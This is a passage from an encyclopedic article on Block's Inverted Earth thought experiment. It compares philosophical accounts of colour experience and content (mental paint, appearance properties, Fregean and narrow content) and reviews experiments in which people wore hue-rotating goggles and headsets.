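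| Swampman, who settled on Earth and then moved with lenses | no experience | blue at first, yellow once resettled | blue |
| A Swampman who forms on Inverted Earth with lenses already in his eyes | no experience | yellow, once settled | depends on whether the lenses are part of him |

Under the 1998 criterion, the content of Swampman's experience shifts when he moves, so Tye would have to explain how the sky looks to Swampman halfway through the change. In 2000 he avoided this by treating lenses inserted later as interference, for Swampman as well as for the traveller. Speaks asks whether this can work for a Swampman who forms with the lenses already in his eyes. Nobody has tampered with those eyes, and they have no earlier natural state to restore. If the lenses are part of him, the sky looks yellow to him but blue to an exactly similar Swampman who formed on Earth and moved. According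 to Peters, Tye later came to agree with Dretske that Swampman has no experiences.

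## Accounts on which the look of colours does not depend on the environment

On Dretske's theory, the yellow sky looks blue to the traveller but yellow to an internal duplicate whose ancestors came from Inverted Earth. Many philosophers agree that it still looks blue to her but think it would look blue to the duplicate too, because his brain is in the same state as hers. They then have to explain what makes the sky look blue, if neither surroundings nor ancestry does, and what the traveller's experience of it represents.

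### Mental paint

In Block's view, the traveller's experience comes to represent the sky as yellow, but a quality of the experience itself makes the sky look blue. In *Attention and Mental Paint*, Block (2010) uses "mental paint" for qualities of perception that neither its representational content nor the things people are directly aware of can capture. He took the phrase from Harman, who had denied that people are aware of any such thing. Similarly, a new key can make the blue ink on a map stand for forests instead of lakes without changing the ink's colour.

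One objection to mental paint is that it makes the connection between an experience's character and its content look accidental. Chalmers (2004) argues in *The Representational Character of Experience* that people whose experiences are exactly alike seem to represent the world alike in important ways. A brain in a vat with experiences just like his would represent a desk with a computer on it, as he does. Block can accept this for shapes and positions, since his argument requires only that the same colour experience can represent different colours.

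Alex Byrne raises another problem for mental paint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An experience of a blue triangle beside a red square clearly differs from one of a red triangle beside a blue square. But if each experience were just a collection of qualities, both would contain the same four, for blue, red, triangular and square. A defender of mental paint therefore has to add a quality for seeing a red square and another for seeing a red triangle. Any experience with the red-square quality must also have the red quality. Representationalists can easily explain this, because nothing can look red and square without looking red. Sense-datum theorists can say that a red, square sense datum is red. But if the red-square quality is just another kind of paint, there is no obvious reason why an experience that has it must also have the red quality.

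Block could reply that mental paint has an arrangement, as real paint does when it forms a square patch on a canvas. He would then have to explain what makes an arrangement of mental paint square. If he says that the experience represents a square, he explains the spatial part of phenomenal character just as a representationalist would. If he appeals to the organisation of the brain, he must explain how that organisation makes something look square.

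### Appearance properties

Sydney Shoemaker agrees with Block that two people can see the same colour accurately although it looks different to them, but he wants to keep representationalism. He argues that colour experience represents both a thing's colour and an appearance property, which is tied to how the thing looks to a kind of perceiver. On this account, the traveller's experience comes to represent the sky as yellow, but the sky looks the same to her because her experience still represents it as having the appearance property that Earth's sky seemed to have.

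Shoemaker, in *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, supports this with the example of a table that is partly in shadow. The shaded part looks different to him from the rest, but it does not look to be a different colour, and he is not misperceiving it. He argues that the difference is not just that one part looks shaded, because the two parts can look different in this way even when he cannot tell whether a shadow or a change of colour is responsible. He infers that they appear to differ in some other kind of property. This inference relies on the principle that whenever something looks a certain way, there is a property it looks to have. Block can reject this principle and say that the difference lies in the experience.

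Shoemaker changed his mind about what these properties are. In 1994 he held that a thing has one exactly when it produces a certain sort of experience in someone viewing it in normal light. On this view, the sky of Inverted Earth has the right property while the traveller is looking at it, so her experience is accurate. But a thing has this property only while someone perceives it, and the sky does not seem to lose anything when people close their eyes.

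By 2002 he had turned to an idea he had earlier rejected, that appearance properties include dispositions to produce such experiences. Chalmers reports an objection from Andy Egan and Brad Thompson, who asked which perceivers the dispositions affect. If the answer is the person having the experience, then Jones's experience represents a disposition to affect Jones, and Twin Jones's represents a disposition to affect Twin Jones. Their experiences would have the same character but represent different properties. Naming a community instead of a person leads to the same problem. The traveller's lenses raise another problem, because the yellow sky is not disposed to produce blue experiences in people with ordinary human eyes. She therefore sees its appearance accurately only if people with lenses count as a separate kind of perceiver. Tye was troubled by a similar question, whether the lenses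 are part of her visual system.

Shoemaker also proposed that experience represents a broader disposition, which is to produce that experience in at least one sort of creature in some circumstances. Internal duplicates can both represent this property, and the sky of Inverted Earth has it. But everything else has it too, since there could be a creature to which a ripe tomato looked the way the sky looks to us. No experience could then misrepresent a thing's appearance. Egan suggested that experience attributes a disposition to affect "me". Chalmers doubts that this is a single property that two people could both see things as having. Shoemaker revised his account again in 2006 and 2019.

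All these definitions mention a type of experience, so a strong representationalist who adopts one risks the circularity that Macpherson found in defining red by the experiences it causes. Shoemaker avoids this by sorting experiences according to their qualia, which he identifies with properties of the brain. But he also writes that qualia give experiences their phenomenal character, which makes it hard to see what representing an appearance property adds and brings his view close to Block's.

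### Colours relative to perceivers

A relativist about colour doesn't need the second property, because she takes colours themselves to be relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares colour to motion. A tomato in a train passenger's lunchbox is moving relative to someone on the platform and still relative to the passenger, and both see its motion correctly. Similarly, the sky of Inverted Earth might be yellow relative to the local people and blue relative to someone wearing the lenses. The traveller would then see its colour correctly even on her first morning.

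Shoemaker finds this implausible. He argues that if everyone's colour experiences became inverted overnight, grass would not turn red, and people would stop saying that it looked red once they were used to the change. A relativist who is a strong representationalist also faces the circle, because relativists usually define "blue relative to her" as "disposed to cause blue experiences in perceivers like her".

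### Colours that nothing has

Some representationalists avoid the circle by treating blue as a simple quality that experience represents but that nothing has. Weger (2022) defends a version called figurative projectivism in *Is Representationalism Committed to Colour Physicalism?*. Pautz describes the general idea in *How Does Colour Experience Represent the World?* as the view that tomatoes are collections of particles and fields without any such qualities, and that people evolved to see them as coloured only because this helps in telling objects apart.

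On this view, the traveller's experience falsely represents the sky of Inverted Earth as blue, just as it falsely represented Earth's sky as blue. The move therefore changes neither how the sky looks to her nor how accurately she sees it. Her lenses do not put her at a disadvantage, but only because everyone is always under the same illusion. Chalmers considers this a serious drawback.

The account also makes it harder to explain how experience represents anything. Dretske and Tye could appeal to past encounters with blue things, but no brain state can have tracked a quality that nothing has ever had. Weger accepts that tracking theories need real colours, and thinks representationalists should give up those theories. Pautz asks what relation could then connect the brain to such a quality, and whether it would have to be a "spooky", non-physical one. Without an answer, representationalists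 can no longer expect to explain consciousness in physical terms.

Michael Thau holds a related view, on which vision represents only appearance properties, not colours. People form beliefs about colour because each appearance usually goes with a certain colour. This view fits the traveller's case well. Her experience stays the same, but her beliefs can change because the appearance that went with blue on Earth goes with yellow on Inverted Earth. Macpherson's puzzle about seeing the sky as blue while believing that it is yellow does not arise, since her experience represents neither colour. A drawback of the view is that it implies nobody has ever seen anything as blue.

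### Fregean content

Chalmers keeps ordinary colours in the content of experience and adds a way of picking them out, called a mode of presentation. He models this on Gottlob Frege's account of names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but the first picks it out as a bright object in the evening sky and the second as one in the morning sky. A phenomenally green experience is one with the character that experiences of green things typically have in our community. As a first approximation, Chalmers proposes that such an experience represents the object causing it as having the property that usually causes phenomenally green experiences in normal conditions. The experience is inaccurate if no object is causing it, or if strange lighting makes a red object cause it.

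The traveller's experience picks out the sky's colour as the property that usually causes phenomenally blue experiences. On Earth that property was blue. On Inverted Earth, once yellow has become the usual cause, the same mode of presentation picks out yellow. Her experience then accurately represents the sky as yellow, though the sky looks the same to her as before. On this account a disposition only helps to determine which colour the experience attributes, and is not itself attributed to things, as it is on Shoemaker's account.

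Chalmers can answer both of Block's arguments. On Chalmers's account, the traveller's experiences of the two skies represent different colours but share a mode of presentation, which is the content that corresponds to phenomenal character. Her experiences of the red tomato on Earth and the red grass on Inverted Earth represent the same colour under different modes of presentation. Block's second argument depends on there being no other relevant difference in content between these experiences, so it fails if Chalmers is right.

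These accounts also avoid the halfway problem. For a period, there may be no fact about whether blue or yellow is the usual cause. This makes it indeterminate whether the traveller sees the sky accurately, but it does not affect how the sky looks.

As an explanation of phenomenal character, however, the account is circular. The mode of presentation mentions phenomenally blue experiences, and anyone who understands it already has the idea of the sky's looking blue. If "experiences of this kind" replaces "phenomenally blue experiences", the account must specify what makes experiences belong to that kind. If they belong to it because they have the same character, the account is still circular. If they belong to it because they involve Z-oscillations, the account is not circular, but the brain state seems to explain the look of the sky without the content.

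Chalmers argues that each type of phenomenal character always goes with a certain content, but he calls his view nonreductive and does not claim to explain character in other terms. Any sensory quality with regular causes could have a content of this form, so Block can accept the connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Block later defended modes of presentation in perception. Fregean content therefore preserves the claim that character and content go together, but it gives Block no reason to abandon mental paint.

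A condition about usual causes also seems remote from what people notice when they look at the sky, which just seems blue. Chalmers later added a second layer of content, on which experience represents a simple, perfect blue that nothing in our world has. The traveller's experience would not meet this ideal standard on either planet, but it would become accurate by the ordinary standard once yellow was its usual cause.

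### Narrow content

Modes of presentation are one kind of narrow content, which is content that internal duplicates share even if their surroundings differ. Putnam's and Burge's arguments are compatible with narrow content, since Oscar and his double might both think of the stuff in lakes as a clear, drinkable liquid. Georges Rey and Stephen White have used narrow content to defend representationalism about experience.

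A simple way to define narrow content is as a rule that takes a setting and gives the colour that a brain state would represent there. Let *f*<sub>Z</sub> be the rule for Z-oscillations and *f*<sub>W</sub> the rule for W-oscillations. If a setting consists of a planet together with the eyes a person has lived there with, then:

- *f*<sub>Z</sub>(Earth, ordinary eyes) = blue, and *f*<sub>Z</sub>(Inverted Earth, lenses) = yellow
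- *f*<sub>W</sub>(Earth, ordinary eyes) = yellow, and *f*<sub>W</sub>(Inverted Earth, lenses) = blue

The traveller's experience of the sky has *f*<sub>Z</sub> as its narrow content before and after the move, so a representationalist can say that the experience's character stays the same. Prosser's *The Two-Dimensional Content of Consciousness* develops a related idea using what Robert Stalnaker called the diagonal proposition. To find it, one takes each way the world might be, works out what the experience would represent if the world really were that way, and asks whether the experience would then be accurate.

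The rules *f*<sub>Z</sub> and *f*<sub>W</sub> are different, as the account requires. But *f*<sub>Z</sub> does not select blue over yellow until someone specifies a setting, so it is unclear why an experience with this content should make the sky look blue. A defender might say that each experience gets its narrow content from its place in a network of similarities to other experiences. This view is close to the short-arm functionalism described earlier, and the possibility of an inverted spectrum threatens both.

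### Character as the source of content

Other philosophers explain representation in terms of consciousness, rather than the reverse. John Searle holds that all genuine representation depends on consciousness. Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Charles Siewert make the more limited claim that at least one important kind of content comes from phenomenal character. Siewert points out that when something looks X-shaped to a person, the character of the experience alone seems to determine that the experience is accurate only if something roughly X-shaped is there. Unlike a mark on paper, the experience needs no interpretation to represent that shape.

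*Perception and the Fall from Eden* notes that a correlation between the character and content of experience is compatible both with Dretske and Tye's view that content grounds character and with Searle, Horgan and Tienson's view that character grounds content. On the second view, the traveller's experience has some of its content because the sky looks blue to her, and it does not need any particular content for the sky to look that way.

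Siewert's point is less helpful for deciding which colour the traveller's experience represents. If its character is enough to represent the sky as blue, she has been under an illusion for fifty years. If its character supplies only a mode of presentation, her experience can come to represent yellow, as Chalmers holds. It is hard to imagine an accurate experience of a circle that is exactly like seeing an X, but Shoemaker and Chalmers both think that exactly similar colour experiences could be accurate about different colours. On either version, these philosophers cannot use content to explain why anything looks blue.

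### Spatial content and the structure of the brain

In *What the Senses Cannot 'Say'*, Morgan argues that the subject's intrinsic features determine the spatial content of experience. He starts from Berkeley's Law, his name for the principle that, for creatures with perceptual systems like ours, any experience of something coloured must also be an experience of something extended in space. People can believe that a thing is red without having any belief about its size or shape, but they apparently cannot see red without seeing it cover some area, however small.

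He considers possible exceptions. In chromesthesia, a form of synaesthesia, sounds trigger experiences of colour, but people who have it report coloured shapes that move. RM, a patient with Balint's syndrome, could report the colours of letters although he did not know where they were. But RM also said of one letter that he could "see the line and how it comes up", which suggests he still had some experience of space.

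To show that tracking theories conflict with Berkeley's Law, Morgan imagines the Treeple, intelligent creatures rooted in the ground like trees. Silent, odourless red predators eat their leaves. When red light strikes the leaves, a part of the Treeple's nervous system that is intrinsically like the visual areas of a human brain goes into a state R, and they take evasive action. Natural selection has given R the function of indicating red. The predators are all the same size, so R did not need to indicate anything about extension. According to Dretske's theory, the Treeple therefore experience red without experiencing anything extended, which the law rules out.

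One might reply that R indicates predators rather than red. Morgan answers by adding blue predators that eat the fruit, so the Treeple must tell the colours apart to choose the right defence. This makes it more plausible that their states track colour, though the states could still represent leaf-eaters and fruit-eaters instead. A tracking theorist could also question the anatomy, since a creature that registers no positions would have little use for a brain area built like our visual areas. As Morgan admits, a committed tracking theorist can also deny Berkeley's Law.

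Morgan's own explanation is that visual experience uses feature maps, which resemble grids with symbols in their cells. If a symbol for red occupies cells A1, B2 and C3, the map represents a red diagonal line. Cells that are close together on the map need not be next to each other in the brain. They might count as close if the brain quickly processes their information together. Closeness in this sense depends only on the brain's workings, so on Morgan's proposal internal duplicates see the same shapes wherever they live. An externalist could say instead that each cell gets its place on the map from the location it has the function of indicating. Morgan replies that the cells might have no such functions, and that the map gets its structure from how the brain treats it.

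This gives Block one way to meet Byrne's problem, because a map with a symbol for red in a square block of cells must contain a symbol for red. But it does not settle the dispute about the traveller, because Morgan allows that the symbols may get their colour content from the environment, as tracking theories hold. A symbol that stood for red on Earth could then come to stand for green on Inverted Earth, and a strong representationalist would conclude that the diagonal line had gone from looking red to looking green without changing its shape.

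### The accounts compared

The table shows what each account implies about the traveller after fifty years, assuming that yellow is by then the normal cause of her Z-oscillations.

| Account | What her experience represents the sky as being | How the sky looks to her, and why | Is she under an illusion about the sky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental paint (Block) | yellow | blue, because of a quality of the experience itself | no |
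| Appearance properties (Shoemaker) | yellow, with the appearance property Earth's sky seemed to have | blue, because her experience represents that appearance property | not about its colour; about its appearance, only on some versions |
| Colour relativism | blue relative to perceivers like her | blue, because it affects such perceivers in that way | no |
| Uninstantiated colours (Weger) | blue, a quality that nothing has | blue, because her experience represents that quality | yes, as she was on Earth |
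| Appearances without colours (Thau) | neither blue nor yellow, only as having an appearance property | blue, because her experience represents that property | not about its colour; Thau leaves open whether things have the appearances |
| Fregean content (Chalmers in 2004) | yellow, as the usual cause of phenomenally blue experiences | blue; the mode of presentation goes with this look but does not explain it | no |
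| Narrow content (Rey, White) | yellow in this setting, by a rule that gives blue on Earth | blue, because the rule has not changed | no |
| Character as the source of content (Siewert, Horgan and Tienson) | blue, or yellow under a mode of presentation | blue, which content does not explain | yes if blue, no if yellow |
| Intrinsic spatial content (Morgan) | the same shapes as on Earth; colour left open | the same shapes; colour left open | left open |

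## Whether colours can be inverted unnoticed, and what altered-colour experiments show

The traveller can wake up on Inverted Earth without noticing a change only if her lenses exactly cancel out the planet's inverted colours. Irregularities in human colour vision make this difficult. Researchers have tested goggles and headsets that change the colours of everything in view, which is similar to Harman's example of someone wearing inverting lenses on Earth.

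### Hue, saturation and lightness

Colours differ in hue, saturation and lightness. Hue distinguishes red from yellow or green. Saturation is how vivid a colour is, so pastels have little of it and greys have none. Lightness runs from black to white. Colour scientists combine these dimensions in a solid, with lightness as its vertical axis, saturation as distance from the axis and hue as the angle around it.

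Some hues look like mixtures of others. Every orange, for example, looks both reddish and yellowish. But there is a green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish, and there are similarly unmixed shades of red, blue and yellow. Colour scientists call these four the unique hues. They form two opponent pairs, red with green and blue with yellow, because nothing looks reddish green or bluish yellow.

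The inversion in Block's story turns the circle of hues through 180 degrees. Red and green change places, as do blue and yellow, and a yellowish red becomes a bluish green. A smaller turn would be easier to detect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a turn of 45 degrees would make pure red look orange, so a person would see a mixture where everyone else saw none. A half turn also suits Block's story because the planet's inversion and the lenses' inversion together bring every hue back to where it started.

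### Irregularities in human colour space

The full colour solid is lopsided, so a half turn does not fit it as neatly as it fits the colour circle. Yellow is most vivid when light, and blue when fairly dark. On a standard computer screen, the strongest pure yellow has about thirteen times the luminance (light weighted by the eye's sensitivity to it) of the strongest pure blue. If Locke's two men compared the most vivid blue and the most vivid yellow they could find, the man with inverted vision would therefore say the "blue" one was lighter, and the other man would disagree.

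Colours also differ in how much their appearance changes when they are made darker or paler. Dark blue still looks blue, but dark yellow looks brown, which people regard as a different colour. Similarly, a pale bluish red is pink, which looks unlike vivid bluish red, whereas a pale greenish yellow still resembles vivid greenish yellow.

The hues are also unevenly spaced. People can distinguish more steps between red and blue than between green and yellow, and a half turn of the hue circle replaces the purples with yellowish greens. If there were twenty distinguishable purples and only fifteen yellowish greens, some purples would have to share a replacement. Someone with inverted vision would then be unable to distinguish some purple flowers that other people could tell apart.

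The psychologist Stephen Palmer has suggested three inversions that avoid the problem with lightness. One reverses only red and green. Another reverses blue and yellow together with black and white, so that light yellow changes places with dark blue. The third reverses all three pairs. None of these removes the difference in the number of steps. In *Spectrum Inversion*, Ross reports a further objection from Justin Broackes, who argues that vivid red and vivid green differ enough in lightness that exchanging them would also require exchanging black and white, which people would notice.

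These irregularities are more damaging to Locke's case than to Block's. The traveller's lenses undo whatever the planet does to colours, so she would still find the most vivid yellow lighter than the most vivid blue. Even an irregular rule for exchanging colours would work, as long as it never gave two colours the same replacement and the lenses reversed it exactly. A plain half turn would not work because it turns several purples into a single yellowish green, and no lens could recover which was which, but Block could choose a rule that keeps them distinct.

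Her neighbours' colour words are a greater difficulty. Suppose she sees a navy coat and calls it blue. The coat is really dark yellow, so it looks brown to local people with ordinary human eyes. They use "blue" for yellow things such as the sky, and would probably have another word for the coat. Exchanging black and white as well would move the problem from the coat to the sky, since the counterpart of pale blue would then be brown. Block could give the local people unusual eyes, or he could leave them out, since his argument against causal covariation theorists does not need them.

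### What the lenses would have to do

No ordinary coloured filter could serve as the traveller's lenses, because a filter can only reduce the light at each wavelength. A dark blue filter might make Inverted Earth's yellow sky look blue by removing nearly all its middle and long wavelengths. But the lenses must also make the planet's blue bananas look yellow, and through this filter the bananas would still look blue, as would white paper.

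The lenses would therefore have to convert light from one wavelength to another. Fluorescent materials can do this to some extent, but they emit the new light in all directions, which would destroy the image. The lenses would also have to handle metamers, different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to people, which Shoemaker (2002) discusses in *Content, Character and Color I*. Two yellow surfaces that look alike may reflect quite different light, and the lenses would have to make both look the same blue. A device that acts on each wavelength separately would often make the two surfaces look different.

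A camera, a computer and a screen can exchange colours, because a camera reduces the light at each point to three numbers and software can change them. But the traveller would soon notice the equipment. A biological inversion would be less conspicuous. Ross reports that Block thinks inversion is possible in nature, because the cones that respond to middle and long wavelengths could have each other's pigments. This would invert red and green but not blue and yellow, and the traveller needs both pairs inverted.

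Block can make his philosophical argument with a hypothetical device. But every real device so far has changed more than hue, which limits what experiments can show.

### Creatures with regular colour spaces

Human colour vision might be a poor guide to what is possible. Functionalists claim to say what colour experience is in any creature, so Block argues that a creature with a symmetrical colour space would refute them even if human vision could not be inverted. People have a separate name for pale red, "pink", but not for pale green. This may be due to human genes. Block imagines people who find it equally natural to name both. Shoemaker suggested a creature that sees only black, white and greys, with each light grey exchanged for a dark one.

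In *Color and the Inverted Spectrum* (2000), Kalderon and Hilbert argue that every possible version of the inverted spectrum argument fails. They hold that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). A quality space is a creature's range of colour experiences, ordered by similarity. On their theory, an experience's place in this ordering settles its phenomenal character.

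A creature with just two colour experiences would show why this theory needs asymmetry. Each experience would differ from the other by the same amount, so nothing about the ordering would distinguish their places. If place settles character, the two experiences should be alike, but the creature could tell them apart. Kalderon and Hilbert must therefore deny that such a creature is possible or find something else that distinguishes its experiences. They might appeal to links with feelings and behaviour. Red strikes people as warm and blue as cool, and perhaps any real creature's colour experiences would have links of this kind.

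But this does not show that every creature must have such links. Someone who agrees with Block that experiences have qualities of their own will see no reason why the two-colour creature is impossible. Ross mentions a similar objection, from David Chalmers and Joseph Levine, to Austen Clark's theory that similarity relations explain what colour experiences are like. They object that a complete account of how experiences are related may leave out what each one is like.

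Shoemaker has another argument that does not require colour space to be symmetrical. Suppose two species have colour spaces with the same irregular shape, but their visual systems group surfaces somewhat differently. Both species can see the surface colours A and B, but their places in the first species' ordering are swapped in the second's. If a colour's place in the ordering determines how it looks, A looks to the first species as B looks to the second, and B looks to the first as A looks to the second, yet neither species need be mistaken.

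This inversion would be detectable, because the two species would disagree about which colours are similar. That matters to an argument against functionalism, because such an argument needs the two species' experiences to have the same causal role, whereas an argument against representationalism needs only two accurate experiences of the same colour that differ in character. Kalderon replied that different perceivers in the same circumstances can see different qualitative aspects of a single colour, so their experiences would also differ in content. Shoemaker's appearance properties also allow experiences of the same colour to differ in content, so by this stage both sides agree that colour experience represents more than which colour a thing has.

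### Differences between ordinary people

Real people also differ in how they see colours. Leo Hurvich and colleagues reported in 1968 that 50 subjects placed unique green at wavelengths from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light of 505 nanometres would therefore look slightly yellowish to someone whose unique green is at 490 and slightly bluish to someone whose unique green is at 520.

Differences in how people see colour can replace inversion in an argument against representationalism, as they do in Aydede's case of Sam and Eve, who see the same light differently. A representationalist can answer that one of them is wrong, though it may be impossible to find out which. Brown (2022), in *Colour variation without objective colour*, notes that such differences are hard to classify as errors when they come from normal variation in the eye.

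Philosophers who refuse to favour either person can accept colour relativism, on which both are right, or deny that objects have colours, in which case both are wrong. Brown prefers the second option, arguing that if an experience counts as accurate merely because an object caused it, we say almost nothing by calling it accurate.

However, these differences between people cannot test whether the environment fixes colour experience, as the traveller's case is meant to. The two people have different eyes, so a phenomenal internalist would expect the light to look different to them.

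### Six days with rotated colours

Grush, Jaswal and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, tested whether people adapt to a change in every hue. They fixed a video camera and sealed goggles to a bicycle helmet, and a laptop rotated the hues in the video by 120 degrees before the wearer saw it. Red things looked blue, blue things green and green things red. They chose this rotation because it replaces each primary colour with another, which made colour words easier to test.

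The two subjects, Rick Grush and Justin Knoepfler, also co-wrote the paper. Grush wore the equipment for several hours a day for a week. Knoepfler wore it for six days without a break, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark with his eyes closed. The researchers tested them with the equipment on before altering the colours, just after, at the end of the period, and once the colours were back to normal. They describe the work as a pilot study, and its results can only be suggestive with two subjects.

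Colour constancy, the tendency of objects to keep their apparent colour when the light changes, changed most clearly. At first it vanished. Switching on the office light changed the hue of everything Grush saw, and a wooden block seemed to change colour as he turned it in his hand. Within a few days, the colours around both subjects looked stable again. When Knoepfler took off the equipment, he had lost constancy for normal colours, and it took a few hours to return. Grush, who had switched back and forth all week, had constancy with both altered and normal colours. This is a change in how the visual system is calibrated to allow for the light.

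The subjects' use of colour words changed less than one might expect. They practised by building with coloured blocks from instructions that used the blocks' real colours, and soon found it easy to pick up the green block although it looked red. But at the end, using the words this way still felt like translating. Knoepfler's reaction times when naming the colours in which colour words were printed also showed no significant effect.

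Both subjects reported that the look of the colours did not adapt at all. Stop signs still looked blue, the sky green and broccoli red. Twice towards the end, Knoepfler panicked because everything suddenly seemed normal and he thought the equipment had failed. When he checked his hand, it still looked purple. He had stopped finding purple hands strange, but this does not mean his hand had gone back to looking the way it used to.

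Knoepfler's expectations about colour may have changed too. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey usually make it very slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow they expect to see. Knoepfler's settings were off by about 3.5 per cent on average before his colours were altered, and by about 0.5 per cent afterwards. The effect weakened even for things he had not seen during the six days, such as fire engines. Grush and colleagues speculate that part of his visual system was beginning to store an inaccurate memory of what yellow was like. This gives a little support to Tye's claim that memories of colour can change, but Knoepfler had spent six days in altered light, whereas the light reaching the traveller's retina stays the same.

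The subjects also rated pictures of food and of women. The table gives their average ratings in standard deviations from the average of each subject's original ratings.

| Pictures | Before the turn | Just after it | End of the period | Colours back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing food | 1.06 | −2.06 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| Unappealing food | −1.23 | −2.12 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Attractive people | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
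| Less attractive people | −1.49 | −1.30 | −1.44 | −1.50 |

Normally appealing food regained about half of its lost appeal, although red salad still looked red. So the subjects' reactions to colours changed while the colours, as far as they could tell, looked the same. This is a difficulty for anyone who defines colour experience by such reactions. Daniel Dennett, who does not separate how something looks from a person's reactions to it, could reply that the two men had already partly adapted, because a change in reactions is the only kind of adaptation there is.

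The results also bear on Alva Noë's theory that seeing a colour consists partly in knowing how its appearance varies as one moves or as the light changes. The appearance of red surfaces still varied in the way characteristic of red, and the subjects apparently learned these patterns, since colour constancy returned. On Noë's theory, the surfaces should then have begun to look red again. He could reply that six days is too short, though other kinds of visual adaptation take less time. The evidence does not rule out Harman's lens-wearer, who adapts perfectly over some years, but neither subject had begun to adapt in that way.

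### Filters, headsets and unusual rearing

People adapt much better to a simple tint. In *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers put on and take off strongly red glasses several times a day for five days. With such glasses, the red fades with time and things look more or less normal again. The study tested whether people could learn through practice to switch quickly between the adapted and normal states, and according to the paper's title, they can. In earlier work, Jay Neitz and colleagues had people wear coloured filters for long periods, and this changed which light looked pure yellow to them. Similarly, after cataract surgery replaces a lens that has yellowed with age, the light that looks white to the patient keeps changing for months.

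All these are changes in calibration. They do affect how things look, since white paper seen through red glasses comes to look less pink. But the visual system can achieve this by responding less to whatever kind of light has become too common, and a weaker response cannot make red and green change places. The same applies to filters that make colours more vivid. Ilic, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to an enhanced color gamut*, found that observers' vision adapted to the stronger contrasts, which partly cancelled the added vividness.

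More recently, Konakanchi, Bosten and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality*, had participants go about everyday activities for four hours wearing a headset that rotated all hues by 120 or 240 degrees. Participants then took the headset off and adjusted lights in a dark room until they looked pure yellow or pure blue. If their vision had begun to compensate for the rotation, it should have distorted ordinary light in the opposite direction and changed their choices, but their choices stayed the same. In the second of two experiments, the data were over a hundred times more likely if nothing had changed than if something had.

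After four hours in the headset, the participants sorted coloured chips, seen in their normal colours, under different lights as well as they had before. Knoepfler lost this constancy for normal colours only after six days without a break, so the two results need not conflict. The headset results support Grush and colleagues on the main point, that people do not quickly adapt to a change of hue, but they are little evidence of what years of wear would do. The software rotated hues using a scheme for screen colours that ignores the eye's uneven sensitivity, so some things would have looked lighter or darker as well as different in hue.

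Headsets can also change colours slowly. Macpherson doubted that people could miss a gradual change in everything they see. *Modeling and Exploiting the Time Course of Chromatic Adaptation*, by Chen, Kondguli and colleagues, describes a power-saving method that relies on users missing a similar change. The light in a virtual scene drifts from daylight white to a greenish tint, at a rate that takes account of the user's adaptation. This makes Lycan's suggestion about slow change a little more credible, but the user's vision adapts because the light has changed, and a green tint preserves most of the differences between colours.

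Colour vision is more malleable early in life. Yoichi Sugita reared infant monkeys for nearly a year in a room lit by only one wavelength at a time. After training they could match colours, but they judged colour similarity differently from other monkeys and had very poor colour constancy. The poor constancy is a failure of calibration. The similarity judgements suggest that colours also looked different to them, though monkeys cannot describe what they see. Either way, the room affected their colour vision by changing how their brains developed, which phenomenal internalists can accept.

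### Why adaptation does not decide between the two camps

If Knoepfler had kept the goggles on for ten years and reported that tomatoes looked red again, his report would fit both phenomenal internalism and the causal covariation theory. A phenomenal internalist would say that his brain had reorganised itself so that tomatoes again caused the state they used to cause. A causal covariation theorist could accept this and add that the state represents red because of its connection with red things.

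Suppose that tomatoes still looked blue to him after ten years. An internalist would expect this if the relevant part of his brain had not changed. A covariation theorist could also explain it, even though red things would have been causing the state for a decade. She could follow Tye and say that the goggles interfere with his eyes, so the decade does not count, or that his memory of how blue things looked has changed along with his experience. Dretske would expect tomatoes to go on looking blue, because goggles would not change the wearer's evolutionary history.

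To test the two camps against each other, an experimenter would have to change what a person's brain states are connected with while leaving the brain states alone. A rough version is already possible: someone could live in a room painted entirely in complementary colours and wear a headset that replaced each hue with its complement. The room would look ordinary to her on the first day. After fifty years, Block and a causal covariation theorist could disagree about her just as they do about the traveller, though both would expect her brain to respond as before and her to say that nothing had changed.

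## Whether colour experience follows the brain or the world

No measurement of the traveller's brain or behaviour could decide between Block and a causal covariation theorist. But similarities in how colours look may provide another way to test tracking theories. If how colours look depends on the properties that people's visual systems track, colours that look alike should correspond to similar tracked properties. Adam Pautz argues that they correspond to similar brain states instead.

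### Purple, blue and green

A surface's reflectance is its disposition to reflect a certain proportion of incoming light at each wavelength. Tye and many other tracking theorists identify colours with types of reflectance, because the visual system can detect reflectances and objects have them whether or not anyone is looking.

Pautz imagines Maxwell looking at a purple grape, a blue ball and a green leaf. Blue looks more like purple than like green. Yet the typical reflectance of blue objects is, if anything, closer to that of green objects than to that of purple ones. The invented figures below show how this can happen. They give the percentage of light each surface reflects in three parts of the spectrum.

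| Surface | Short wavelengths | Middle wavelengths | Long wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple grape | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Blue ball | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Green leaf | 20 | 50 | 10 |

The differences add up to 60 points between the ball and the grape (0 + 20 + 40), but only 50 between the ball and the leaf (30 + 20 + 0).

A tracking theorist could remove the mismatch by measuring similarity differently. If differences at long wavelengths count half as much, the ball is 40 points from the grape and still 50 from the leaf. But she needs a reason for those weights. The obvious reason is that human eyes and brains respond more strongly to some differences than to others, and in that case facts about perceivers explain why blue looks similar to purple.

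Smell provides clearer examples. Citral and one form of limonene both smell of citrus, and one form of carvone smells of mint, but the limonene molecule is more like carvone than citral. Zhao, in *Phenomenal Character, Representational Content, and the Internal Correlation of Experience*, adds that the two mirror-image forms of carvone smell of spearmint and caraway. A tracking theorist might say that people who smell rotten eggs represent a long disjunction of everything with that smell, "hydrogen sulfide or borane or …". Zhao objects that a single pure substance, androstadienone, smells sweaty to some people and floral to others, although nothing seems to be wrong with either group.

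### Hue magnitudes

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert responded to the mismatch in 2003 by analysing colours into four hue magnitudes: reddish, greenish, yellowish and bluish. Each magnitude is a disjunction of reflectances, so a thing is bluish if it has any one of the reflectances that blue, purple and other bluish things have. On this account, blue resembles purple more than it resembles green because blue and purple things are both bluish and green things are not.

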